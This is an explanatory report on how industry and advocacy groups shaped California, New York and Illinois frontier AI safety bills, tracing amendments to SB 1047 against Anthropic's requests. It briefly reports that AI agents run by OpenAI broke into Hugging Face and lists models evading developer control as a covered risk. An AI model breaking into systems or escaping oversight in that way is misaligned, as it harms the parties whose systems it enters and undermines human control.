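# How Industry and Civil Society Have Responded to State Frontier AI Safety Bills, and What Changed in the Text

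## The bills, the parties and the ways a bill is amended

Frontier AI safety bills would place duties on companies that train the most capable AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Three US states have enacted one: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Legislators rewrote all three along the way, and observers disagree about the result. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the California law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

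The laws cover very few companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only a handful of models had passed the computing threshold by mid-2026, according to the law firm alert Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws can apply to a developer with no office in the state if people there can use its models.

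The risks covered are also narrow. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* sets out the California bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

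### A short timeline

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, and later convenes a working group of academics to advise on frontier models.
- June 2025: The working group publishes its final report. The New York legislature passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047.
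- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment appears in January 2026, as the privacy professionals' association recounts in IAPP's *The New Frontier*, and becomes law in March.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signs SB 315. A few duties begin in January 2027 and most in January 2028, by the schedule in the National Law Review.
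- September 2026: Newsom signs bills on independent audits, among others, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, report. Further proposals were pending in California in early December.

According to researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the California, New York and Michigan bills that followed the 2024 veto put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

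### The provisions in dispute

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it determines whether a model is dangerous and what it does if so. The topics SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to cover include the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters, which a thief could copy and run). The developer must publish the framework, review it every year and follow it, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The law requires the developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, but sets no standard for what the safeguards must achieve.

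Published frameworks are the least contested idea in these bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around them and includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples. Safety advocates complain that disclosure alone demands too little. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators had passed, which required companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

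A transparency report covers one model and is published when that model is released. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and the restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. A developer can include this information in the "system card" that many already publish, and it can redact trade secrets or security details if it describes what it removed and why.

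Disputes over incident reporting concern the deadline and the definition of an incident. California allows 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition probably matters more, because it determines whether an event must be reported at all. California's SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if death or bodily injury results. When AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the event fell below the mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

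The parties disagree most sharply about third-party audits. Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial stake in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, objected that the state would make private firms pass "highly subjective" judgments on safety without any national standard to apply, as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. In the same article, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a safety group that helped shape the bill, complained that the audit is too weak. He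 pointed out that the auditor only checks whether a company did what its framework promised, so a company with a poor framework can pass and still release something dangerous.

The two complaints are compatible. An auditor needs fewer national standards to check whether a company has kept its own promises than to judge whether a model is safe. Wisor wants to move toward judging safety, which is harder.

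Whistleblower provisions forbid a developer to punish people who report dangers or violations, and they usually require an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. Their reach depends mostly on who counts as protected. SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the Illinois law also covers contractors. Secondary sources conflict on New York's law. Crowell & Moring list whistleblower protection as common to all three laws, but *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, from the legislative tracking firm MultiState, reports that the final text left it out, along with third-party audits.

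Most of the lobbying over these bills starts with money and liability, which most of the bills cover last. A civil penalty is a fine that the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, seeks in court. California caps it at $1 million per violation. Illinois allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. None of the three laws lets an injured member of the public sue a developer for breaking its safety duties. Some earlier drafts went further and allowed pre-harm enforcement, which lets the state act against a developer before anyone is harmed, for instance by asking a judge to stop a release. A liability shield protects a developer from lawsuits if it has met conditions set by the law.

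### The parties and their usual arguments

Frontier developers took different positions on the bills. Anthropic, which makes Claude, supported SB 53. It wrote that it would prefer a federal law, but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one, and that the bill made binding what the leading companies already did voluntarily. OpenAI backed the Illinois bill. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was still well placed to lead, but that matching laws in three large states could set a national direction. Both companies favored uniform rules, which a company can want to save money as well as to improve safety. Meta and IBM opposed the New York bill. According to PYMNTS, a payments trade publication, they argued that it would put unworkable burdens on small developers, and the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores,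 replied that it covered only companies spending at least $100 million to train a model. The revenue threshold in the enacted laws greatly weakens the small-developer argument against the heaviest duties.

Trade associations speak for many companies, so a member can oppose a bill without signing its own name. TechNet is active in several states. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) represents businesses of every kind, Chamber of Progress the technology industry, and Tech:NYC the technology companies of New York. They repeatedly argue that definitions are vague, that the burden of reporting and audit duties outweighs the benefit, and that each state will write a different law. They often take formal positions short of outright opposition. On SB 53, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association were "oppose unless amended" in September 2025, while Chamber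 of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. Groups that take the conditional position normally say which amendments they want, which makes their influence easier to trace.

Venture investors speak for the startups they finance, and add a constitutional argument. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) rely on the "dormant Commerce Clause", a doctrine that bars states from burdening interstate commerce excessively. They argue that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their own borders. They say the proposals in California and New York risk violating the doctrine because the costs fall largely on people outside the state and far outweigh the local benefit.

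AI safety groups propose bills, which trade associations seldom do openly in this field. The official sponsors of SB 53 were Encode (which began as a youth organization), the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. They argue that competition pushes developers to cut corners and that voluntary promises can lapse. Sponsors help write the first draft, while opponents can only change existing text, so a study that looks only at amendments will understate the sponsors' influence and overstate the opponents'.

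Consumer, labor and civil rights groups usually join coalitions led by others. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, and TechEquity Action supported SB 53. These groups are concerned with present harms, working conditions and public access to technology as well as catastrophe. Part of SB 53 addresses those concerns by creating a body to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and reserving three of its 14 seats for labor organizations and three for public-interest groups.

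Some academics argue that the evidence of catastrophic risk is too thin to justify regulation. The working group that Newsom convened, with leaders from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, answered that better evidence depends on disclosure, since developers hold most of the information. Open-source developers, who publish model weights for anyone to use, object to any duty that assumes they still control a model, because nobody can recall the weights after release. A California committee recognized this in July 2025, when it limited a disclosure about shutdown capability to models that the developer still controls.

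### Where the text can change in California

A legislator, called the bill's author, introduces the first draft. If an outside sponsor proposed the bill, committee documents name the sponsor. The drafts and emails that the author and sponsor exchanged stay private unless someone releases them.

The leaders of each house then send the bill to one or more policy committees, chosen by subject. The Senate has more than 20 of these committees and the Assembly more than 30, according to California Budget Center's *How California Policies Are Made*. At a public hearing, the author presents the bill, and supporters and opponents testify. Committee members can pass the bill, pass it with amendments or reject it. The author consents to most amendments. The California State Assembly glossary defines a "hostile amendment" as one that another member proposes and the author does not support.

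Before the hearing, committee staff publish an analysis, which is the most informative document in the process for outsiders. It describes the bill, lists who supports and opposes it, and quotes from some of their letters. It can also explain amendments that staff and the bill's author have already agreed on. In *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, Bennett (2025) gave reasons for each of a set of changes Wiener had accepted and printed the new wording alongside the old. This shows that the author consented and how staff judged the merits, but not which private conversations came before the agreement. The September 2025 analysis listed thirteen ways the bill had since been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", without linking any change to the opponent who wanted it.

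A bill that would cost the state a significant amount then goes to the Appropriations Committee of the house it is in. Micheli (2024), a Sacramento lobbyist who writes on procedure, gives the thresholds as $50,000 in the Senate and $150,000 in the Assembly. Bills that reach the threshold go onto the suspense file, a holding list that Micheli (2024), in *CA Legislative Explainer*, calls a procedure unique to these two committees. The committee later decides the whole list in one rapid session, without new testimony, and can release a bill with amendments or let it die. Officially the committee considers cost, but cycling advocates, who have lost bills there, complain in CalBike's *Inside the Black Box of Appropriations* that one member with influence over the chair can have a bill shelved. Amendments at this stage can change policy substantially with almost no public explanation.

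The author can then take more amendments on the floor before the full house votes. The bill goes through the same steps in the other house. If that house changes the text, the first house must vote to accept the changes (concurrence), or each house sends three members to a conference committee. The state constitution requires the final text to be in print for 72 hours before the vote. This gives outsiders little time to respond, and official lists of positions can fall behind. In September 2025, the staff warned that some groups might not have updated their positions on SB 53 because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the week before.

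The governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature, but he cannot edit it. He therefore influences the wording earlier, when his staff tell the author what he would accept. There is no public record of those conversations, but a veto message is public, and an author can use it as a guide when drafting the following year's bill.

Organizations that employ lobbyists in California report every quarter how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on. They do not have to report which side they were on or what they asked for. Position letters provide that information where they are available. Many groups post their own letters online, but these may not include everything a group requested.

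### New York and Illinois

New York legislators amend bills in committee and on the floor much as California legislators do, and each new version carries a new letter after the bill number. The process differs from California's after both houses pass a bill. The state constitution gives the governor 10 days to act, or 30 if the legislature has adjourned, but that period starts only when the governor receives the bill. By custom, lawmakers hold a contested bill until the governor asks for it. MultiState cites a ban on non-compete clauses that passed in June 2023, which Governor Hochul requested on 22 December and then vetoed.

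Those months leave time for chapter amendments. The governor's office negotiates changes with the legislative leaders and the sponsor. Hochul then signs the bill as passed, and the leaders introduce a second bill containing the agreed changes. These can be technical corrections or, in MultiState's words, "significant dilutions" of what the legislature approved. No rule obliges the legislature to pass the second bill, but no legislature has yet broken such an agreement. Hochul has used chapter amendments on about one bill in seven, more than any governor before her. They brought the RAISE Act's text much closer to California's, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes.

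Influence is harder to trace at this stage than at any other in the three states. No hearing is held on the negotiation and no committee analyzes the competing drafts, so the public sees only the text before and after. New York does require lobbyists to disclose the bills and officials they lobbied, and letters to the governor go into a file called the bill jacket, which opens to the public after she has acted.

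Amendments are easier to trace in Illinois. Members file each one as a separate numbered document, in committee or on the floor, so every change has a date and a legislator's name on it. Organizations register their positions on "witness slips", which the legislature posts online, and they can file a slip on a particular amendment as well as on the bill. The slips do not show who wrote the amendment. Unlike the other two governors, the Illinois governor has an amendatory veto, which lets him return a bill with specific changes for the legislature to accept or refuse.

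### Four grades of evidence

Because much of the bargaining happens in private, the table sorts claims about who changed a bill into four grades by the evidence behind them, strongest first. The examples are invented.

| Grade | What the record holds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented request followed by matching text | A dated letter, filing or testimony asks for a particular change, and a later version of the bill contains it | A trade group's letter of 3 March asks for "ten days" in place of "two days", and the version of 20 March has "ten days". |
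| Participant's account | Someone who took part describes what happened | A senator tells a reporter that she dropped a licensing clause after a call from one company. |
| Text match | The bill repeats wording from an earlier law, letter or draft | A bill's definition of "outage" is the same, word for word, as one in another state's statute. |
| Timing alone | Lobbying came first and a change followed | A company hires a lobbyist in April, and a committee halves the fine in May. |

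Even when an amendment matches a documented request, the request may not have caused it. Several groups may have asked for the same change, or the bill's author may have planned it anyway. More distinctive requests are better evidence of influence, so a letter that proposes an unusual number or phrase counts for more than one that asks for "clarity".

Participants know things that no document records, but they have reasons to distort them. Lobbyists want their clients to believe the lobbying worked, and legislators want voters to believe that nobody pressured them. An account is more credible when it embarrasses the person giving it, or when people on opposite sides agree on what happened.

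Matching text is especially unreliable evidence of who influenced these bills, because the states copied from one another. California's law served as a model for the Illinois one, and Dunne (2026), of George Washington University, says the three statutes appear to be a deliberately coordinated set with shared definitions. A phrase that first appeared in a company's policy paper may have reached Illinois through the California law, without the company being involved in the Illinois bill.

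Timing is the weakest evidence that a request caused a change, because lobbying, negotiation and amendment all bunch up in the last weeks of a session, as legislatures rush to meet deadlines. Almost any change will therefore follow somebody's request by a few days. The requests that failed offer a partial check. If a group asked for ten changes and got only the two that the governor's office also wanted, the governor's office is the likelier cause.

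## California SB 1047: amended for its critics, then vetoed

Public records rarely show who changed a bill, but those for SB 1047 come close. In July 2024 Anthropic sent a legislative committee a list of the changes it wanted, with its reasons, and readers can compare that list with the text the legislature passed five weeks later. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill between February and September, several of which made concessions to the industry. Most of the industry opposed the bill to the end anyway, and Newsom vetoed it.

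### What the February bill required

Wiener introduced the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), on 7 February. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any other model likely to perform about as well. It set no minimum training cost, so a small company that found a cheap way to match the leading models would have had the same duties as Google.

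Before training a model, developers had to decide whether they could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. The bill's examples included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, and enabling cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. Developers also had to allow for anything other people might add to the model after training.

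A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the remaining duties. Any other developer needed strong cybersecurity, a written "safety and security protocol" (an early form of the safety framework) and the ability to shut the model down. It could not train or release the model while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. The bill defined a shutdown to include all copies and modified versions in the possession of "a person" but did not specify which person, and this wording alarmed open-source developers.

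The bill also created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to write safety standards, review annual certificates and charge fees. Even if a violation hurt nobody, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Courts could issue orders, including an order to delete the model, only if there was harm or an imminent threat. Other sections had little to do with catastrophe. They required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and required both cloud companies and developers to publish uniform prices.

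The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, several technology companies and labor organizations supported it, while Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations opposed it. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, the date given in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

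### Changes for startups and open-source developers

By early June Wiener had made three changes for startups and open-source developers. The bill now covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power. If someone else retrained a model using more than 25 percent of the original computing power, the result no longer counted as a version of the first developer's model. The shutdown duty no longer applied to copies that people had obtained under a license open to anyone without negotiation, which is how most open-source software is distributed.

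The California Chamber of Commerce was not satisfied with the exclusions from the shutdown duty, which it called hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted these objections alongside its proposed amendments in the analysis for a hearing on 18 June 2024. The committee replaced the exclusions with a shorter definition that left out modified versions beyond the developer's control. Staff wrote that open-source models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The new definition still included "a covered model" without specifying whose, until the legislature added the words "controlled by a developer" in August.

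Another of the chamber's complaints led to a change that it is unlikely to have wanted. By June the bill called the safety determination a "limited duty exemption", which developers still had to claim before they began training. The chamber pointed out that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee agreed that the rule was confusing and abolished the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess the risks. A count of amendments that followed industry objections would include this one as a success for the chamber, even though it increased the number of developers with duties.

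The committee also toughened the bill in ways no opponent had requested. It made third-party audits compulsory from 2028, where the earlier text had only an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. It also changed an instruction to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model into a prohibition, because staff thought "refrain" might only mean trying not to release it.

The committee was less sure about fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on new data. It replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who used at least that much computing to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new one, while the original developer remained responsible for versions fine-tuned with less. Staff doubted that the original developer could guarantee the safety of all those versions. OpenAI had said that its models begin to change their behavior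 after 50 to 100 training examples, which staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. A tiny amount of retraining by someone else might therefore make a safe model dangerous, and the original developer would still be responsible. The committee's only solution was to let the new regulator adjust the thresholds from 2027, though not the $100 million minimum.

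Staff wrote that the requirements were "not onerous" and resembled what developers already claimed to do. They also wrote that the computing threshold was roughly ten times what the most advanced models of the day had used. At that threshold, the bill applied to no existing model in June 2024.

### Anthropic's letter and the August package

On 23 July, when the bill was about to go onto the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks. Its position was "support if amended". It promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic requested, and said it might or might not do so if the legislature made only some.

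Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, the state could fine a company for an inadequate safety protocol before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol looked like. Its own safety policy was the first in the industry and less than a year old. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had worked on the policy for months and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic warned that a state agency with no experience building frontier models might easily require the wrong things.

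Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would write and publish their own protocols, and the state would intervene before a catastrophe only if one was imminent or if a company had no protocol, didn't follow it or lied about it. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if a terrorist had misused the model. Anthropic thought this would appeal to people who doubted the risks, since they could take fewer precautions "at their own peril".

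Deterrence relies on a penalty that comes only after people have died. The Assembly privacy committee had quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late. Liability can change what a company does beforehand, but only if the company expects to lose in court and could pay the damages, and a disaster with mass casualties might bankrupt it first.

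The committee released the bill with amendments on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the bill's 3 July text and with the enrolled text, the final version that the Legislature sent to the governor.

| Anthropic's request | Text of 3 July | Enrolled text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophe | Fines for any violation; court orders only after harm or an imminent threat | Fines for breaking safety duties only after harm or an imminent threat; court orders for any violation | Partly adopted |
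| Leave the protocol's content to the company | Protocol must give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Protocol must meet a duty of "reasonable care"; a list of required contents remains | Partly adopted |
| Treat the protocol's quality as a factor in judging reasonable care | Regulator proposes jury instructions that cover the protocol's quality | Quality is one of four listed factors | Adopted |
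| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Division writes guidance and regulations under a five-member board | No Division; the agency writes guidance, thresholds and binding audit rules, which a nine-member board approves | Partly adopted |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance without perjury | Adopted |
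| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Protects reports of any breach of the safety duties, or of unreasonable risk from any model | The same | Refused |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower section | Contractors may not retaliate; they must also notify staff of their rights and run a reporting channel | Contractors may not retaliate; only the developer gives notice and runs a channel | Partly adopted |
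| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Required | Refused |
| Drop uniform public pricing | Required | Absent | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the Division | Developer files it with the Division | Developer publishes a redacted copy, keeps the original while the model is in use and five years longer, and shows it to the attorney general on request | Adopted |
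| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a model with storage under high security | Court may order deletion after harm or an imminent threat | No mention of deletion or secure storage; court may grant any appropriate relief | Partly adopted |
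| Expect less exact reproducibility in testing | Protocol lets outsiders replicate the tests | Developer records tests in that detail before release, when reasonably possible | Partly adopted |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before its release | Pre-release duties apply before any use | Those duties don't apply to training or reasonable evaluation | Adopted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" and delete its catch-all clause | No exclusion; catch-all present | The same, with a separate exemption where a federal contract strictly conflicts | Refused |

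Of these sixteen requests, the legislature adopted five, partly adopted seven and refused four. The evidence that they influenced the text is very strong, because they came first, in writing, and some were distinctive. For example, the July text contained no dollar figure for fine-tuning, and the final text has the $10 million that Anthropic proposed. Wiener confirmed the connection in a statement on 15 August, quoted in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024): "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed". Crouse also reports Wiener's view that he had dealt with the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". Other companies may well have asked for some of the same changes, and the complaint about perjury was widespread.

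The press wrongly described the change in the enforcement row. Crouse wrote that Anthropic had succeeded in removing language about legal action by the attorney general, and Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The final text did allow such suits, but only for an injunction, not a fine. This made the bill stricter on injunctions, since the July version allowed them only after harm or when a threat was imminent. Developers were therefore better protected from early fines but less protected from early injunctions. For a company about to release a model, an injunction could easily cost more than a fine.

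The amendments also tightened the audit requirement for the industry. They moved its start from 2028 in the July text to 2026 in the final text, with binding rules from a state agency to follow. None of the requests in Anthropic's July letter concerned audits.

The drafters added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning to the definition of a new covered model and also to that of a "covered model derivative", a modified copy for which the original developer remained responsible. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million met neither definition. The June analysis shows that the committee meant the original developer to answer for lightly modified copies, so this was probably a mistake, which a court would have had to resolve.

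### "Halfway"

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the new bill appeared to be "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company considered it much better and thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The legislature amended the text again on 22 August, so the enrolled version may include changes that Anthropic had not seen.

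Amodei's letter did not offer the formal support that Anthropic had promised in July if the legislature made every change it had requested. He raised three remaining concerns. The rules for auditors might let the state prescribe safety practices indirectly, since auditors would check compliance with every requirement, including the vague duty of reasonable care. The attorney general could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred. The legislature had not addressed the identity checks, the short reporting deadline or the breadth of the whistleblower protections. Anthropic expected these burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers sensibly.

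Anthropic asked Wiener to undo an expansion of the bill's whistleblower protections, but the request failed because others were pushing for broader ones. The June version protected employees who told the attorney general that a developer was breaking the law. Wiener had just promised the privacy committee that he would expand these protections, and the committee opened its analysis with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies who wanted more freedom to warn the public. By July the bill also protected people who reported a dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law, and it bound contractors as well as developers.

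Anthropic sought a 15-day deadline in SB 1047 in 2024 and did not get it, but the standard deadline in SB 53 is 15 days. The matching text alone does not show that Anthropic's request was the reason.

### The opponents and their reasons

The bill's opponents largely gave different reasons for opposing it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August, after the amendments, that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because national security was at stake. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and push engineers and founders to leave California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company that did business in the state, so companies could not avoid it by moving away, and that Kwon's letter did not criticize any of its provisions. Crouse reports that two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom to criticize the company for opposing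 requirements when it claimed to follow most of them voluntarily.

Meta, which releases the weights of many of its models, argued that no developer could do so safely if the law held it liable for what others did with them. Google, OpenAI and Meta all wrote to lawmakers, and Crouse describes their letters as pleas for more caution to avoid slowing the technology's growth. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also criticized the bill.

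Investors objected to the bill's effect on startups. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, organized a letter from founders who wanted responsibility to fall on people who misuse a model. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the thresholds were arbitrary and could shift, so a growing company could never be sure it was exempt. Platformer reported that AI companies had been loudly claiming the bill would put startup founders in jail. The only basis for that claim was the perjury clause, which applied to officers who lied in a certificate about a model that had cost $100 million.

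Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who helped start the modern boom in image recognition, objected to the bill in *Fortune* in early August. She thought it would punish developers for other people's misuse and discourage companies from releasing open models, which university researchers depend on because they cannot afford to train their own. Platformer reports that dozens of other academics signed a letter with similar complaints.

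On 15 August, shortly before the committee released the amended version, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill. In the passages Platformer quotes, they argued that developers cannot "completely control what end users do with their products", and that trying to certify outcomes would threaten users' privacy. They expected some companies to leave the state or withhold their models from it. They also thought the bill was premature because NIST, the federal standards agency, was still working out how to evaluate models. They considered it misdirected because it largely ignored present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Lofgren added that other AI bills before the California legislature had "a firmer evidentiary basis".

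### The supporters

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind deep learning, supported the bill throughout. According to Platformer, they believed that strong safeguards must be in place before the next generation of models arrives. Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI would have been subject to the bill, announced his support in the last week of August. He compared the bill to the regulation of any other product that might endanger the public.

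In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies asked Newsom in a letter to sign the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also wrote in support. Labor organizations had backed the bill since April, and they had some reason to, since it protected workers who raised alarms and reserved a role for labor representatives in planning CalCompute.

Both sides said the public supported them. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, reported in April that most Californians supported the bill. It also found that 70 percent agreed that powerful future models might be used for dangerous purposes, but someone can agree with that and still dislike the bill.

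### Why the amendments did not move most opponents

The August amendments answered some objections almost completely. They removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, though the agency and the board took over several of the division's powers. The $100 million minimum and the new $10 million threshold excluded nearly every startup.

The amended bill addressed the open-source objection only in part. It limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled. But developers still had to take care that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk, and to describe how their tests covered later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Meta's problem remained because a company that publishes its weights, unlike one that keeps them private, cannot block most of these modifications.

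Amending the bill could not resolve other objections. OpenAI wanted Congress to act instead of California, and Lofgren and her colleagues thought there was too little evidence of catastrophic risk to justify any legislation.

Liability was the most awkward objection to address because the bill's critics disagreed about it. Anthropic would support the bill only if it relied less on rules and more on holding developers responsible when somebody misused a model to cause a catastrophe. The California Chamber of Commerce had told the Assembly in June that liability should rest "with the user who intended to do harm", and Li, the Y Combinator founders and the members of Congress said much the same. Wiener's move toward Anthropic's position therefore brought the bill closer to what these other critics disliked most. There may have been no version that both Anthropic and the chamber would have accepted.

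Tactics probably mattered as well, although the evidence is indirect. A company that expects a veto gains little by endorsing a compromise, and by mid-August eight members of the governor's own party were asking for a veto. Amodei argued in his letter that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents underrated the problem of needless burdens "until very late in the process". The pricing rules, for example, did nothing to prevent a catastrophe, yet they stayed in the bill from February until August.

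### What the concessions bought

Wiener arguably gave up a great deal for very little. No major opponent changed its position after 15 August, and Anthropic, for whom he had made most of the changes, offered only qualified approval. The bill also lost support in the Senate, which had passed the harsher May version by 32 to 1 and accepted the amended one by 30 to 9 on 29 August, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The concessions did not prevent the extra votes against the bill, but those votes probably reflect the campaign more than the text, since few people outside Sacramento had heard of the bill in May and by August it was national news.

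The other reading is that the bill would have failed in the Assembly without the changes. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, seven votes more than the 41 it needed. A handful of members might have withheld their votes if the text had still included the perjury clause and the Division. The bill was at greater risk in Wicks's Appropriations Committee than on the floor, because the committee could have held it on the suspense file without giving a reason. The committee released it with amendments that largely followed a letter addressed to Wicks, and FastDemocracy's vote list shows that she then supported it.

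Nobody can properly test this reading, because the Assembly never voted on the July version. That version had already passed the policy committees, which suggests it had some chance. Still, the changes plausibly helped the bill through Appropriations, and Anthropic's letter of 21 August gave wavering members a useful statement from a leading developer that companies like itself could comply. There is much firmer evidence that the amendments failed to win over the bill's opponents. They may have helped the bill pass all the same, and a legislator who needs 41 votes will care more about that.

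### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but in his veto message he agreed with Wiener on several points. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that California might well need to act alone if Congress did nothing. In making the last point, he rejected OpenAI's main argument. He also disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve.

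Newsom objected chiefly to how the bill determined which models to cover. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, he thought it could give the public a "false sense of security", when smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Hardly any of the opponents had argued this. The startups and their investors wanted fewer models covered, and Wiener had added the $100 million minimum to reassure them, so Newsom was objecting partly to a concession to the bill's critics. His criticism would have applied less to the February draft, which included cheaper models that performed as well as the large ones.

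Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored how a system is used was closer to the objections of Lofgren's group and Li, who wanted the law to concentrate on uses and present harms. He noted that the bill took no account of whether a model worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. But the bill was about mass-casualty weapons and large cyberattacks, and a test based on the setting would miss cases where a general-purpose model helped with either through an ordinary chat window.

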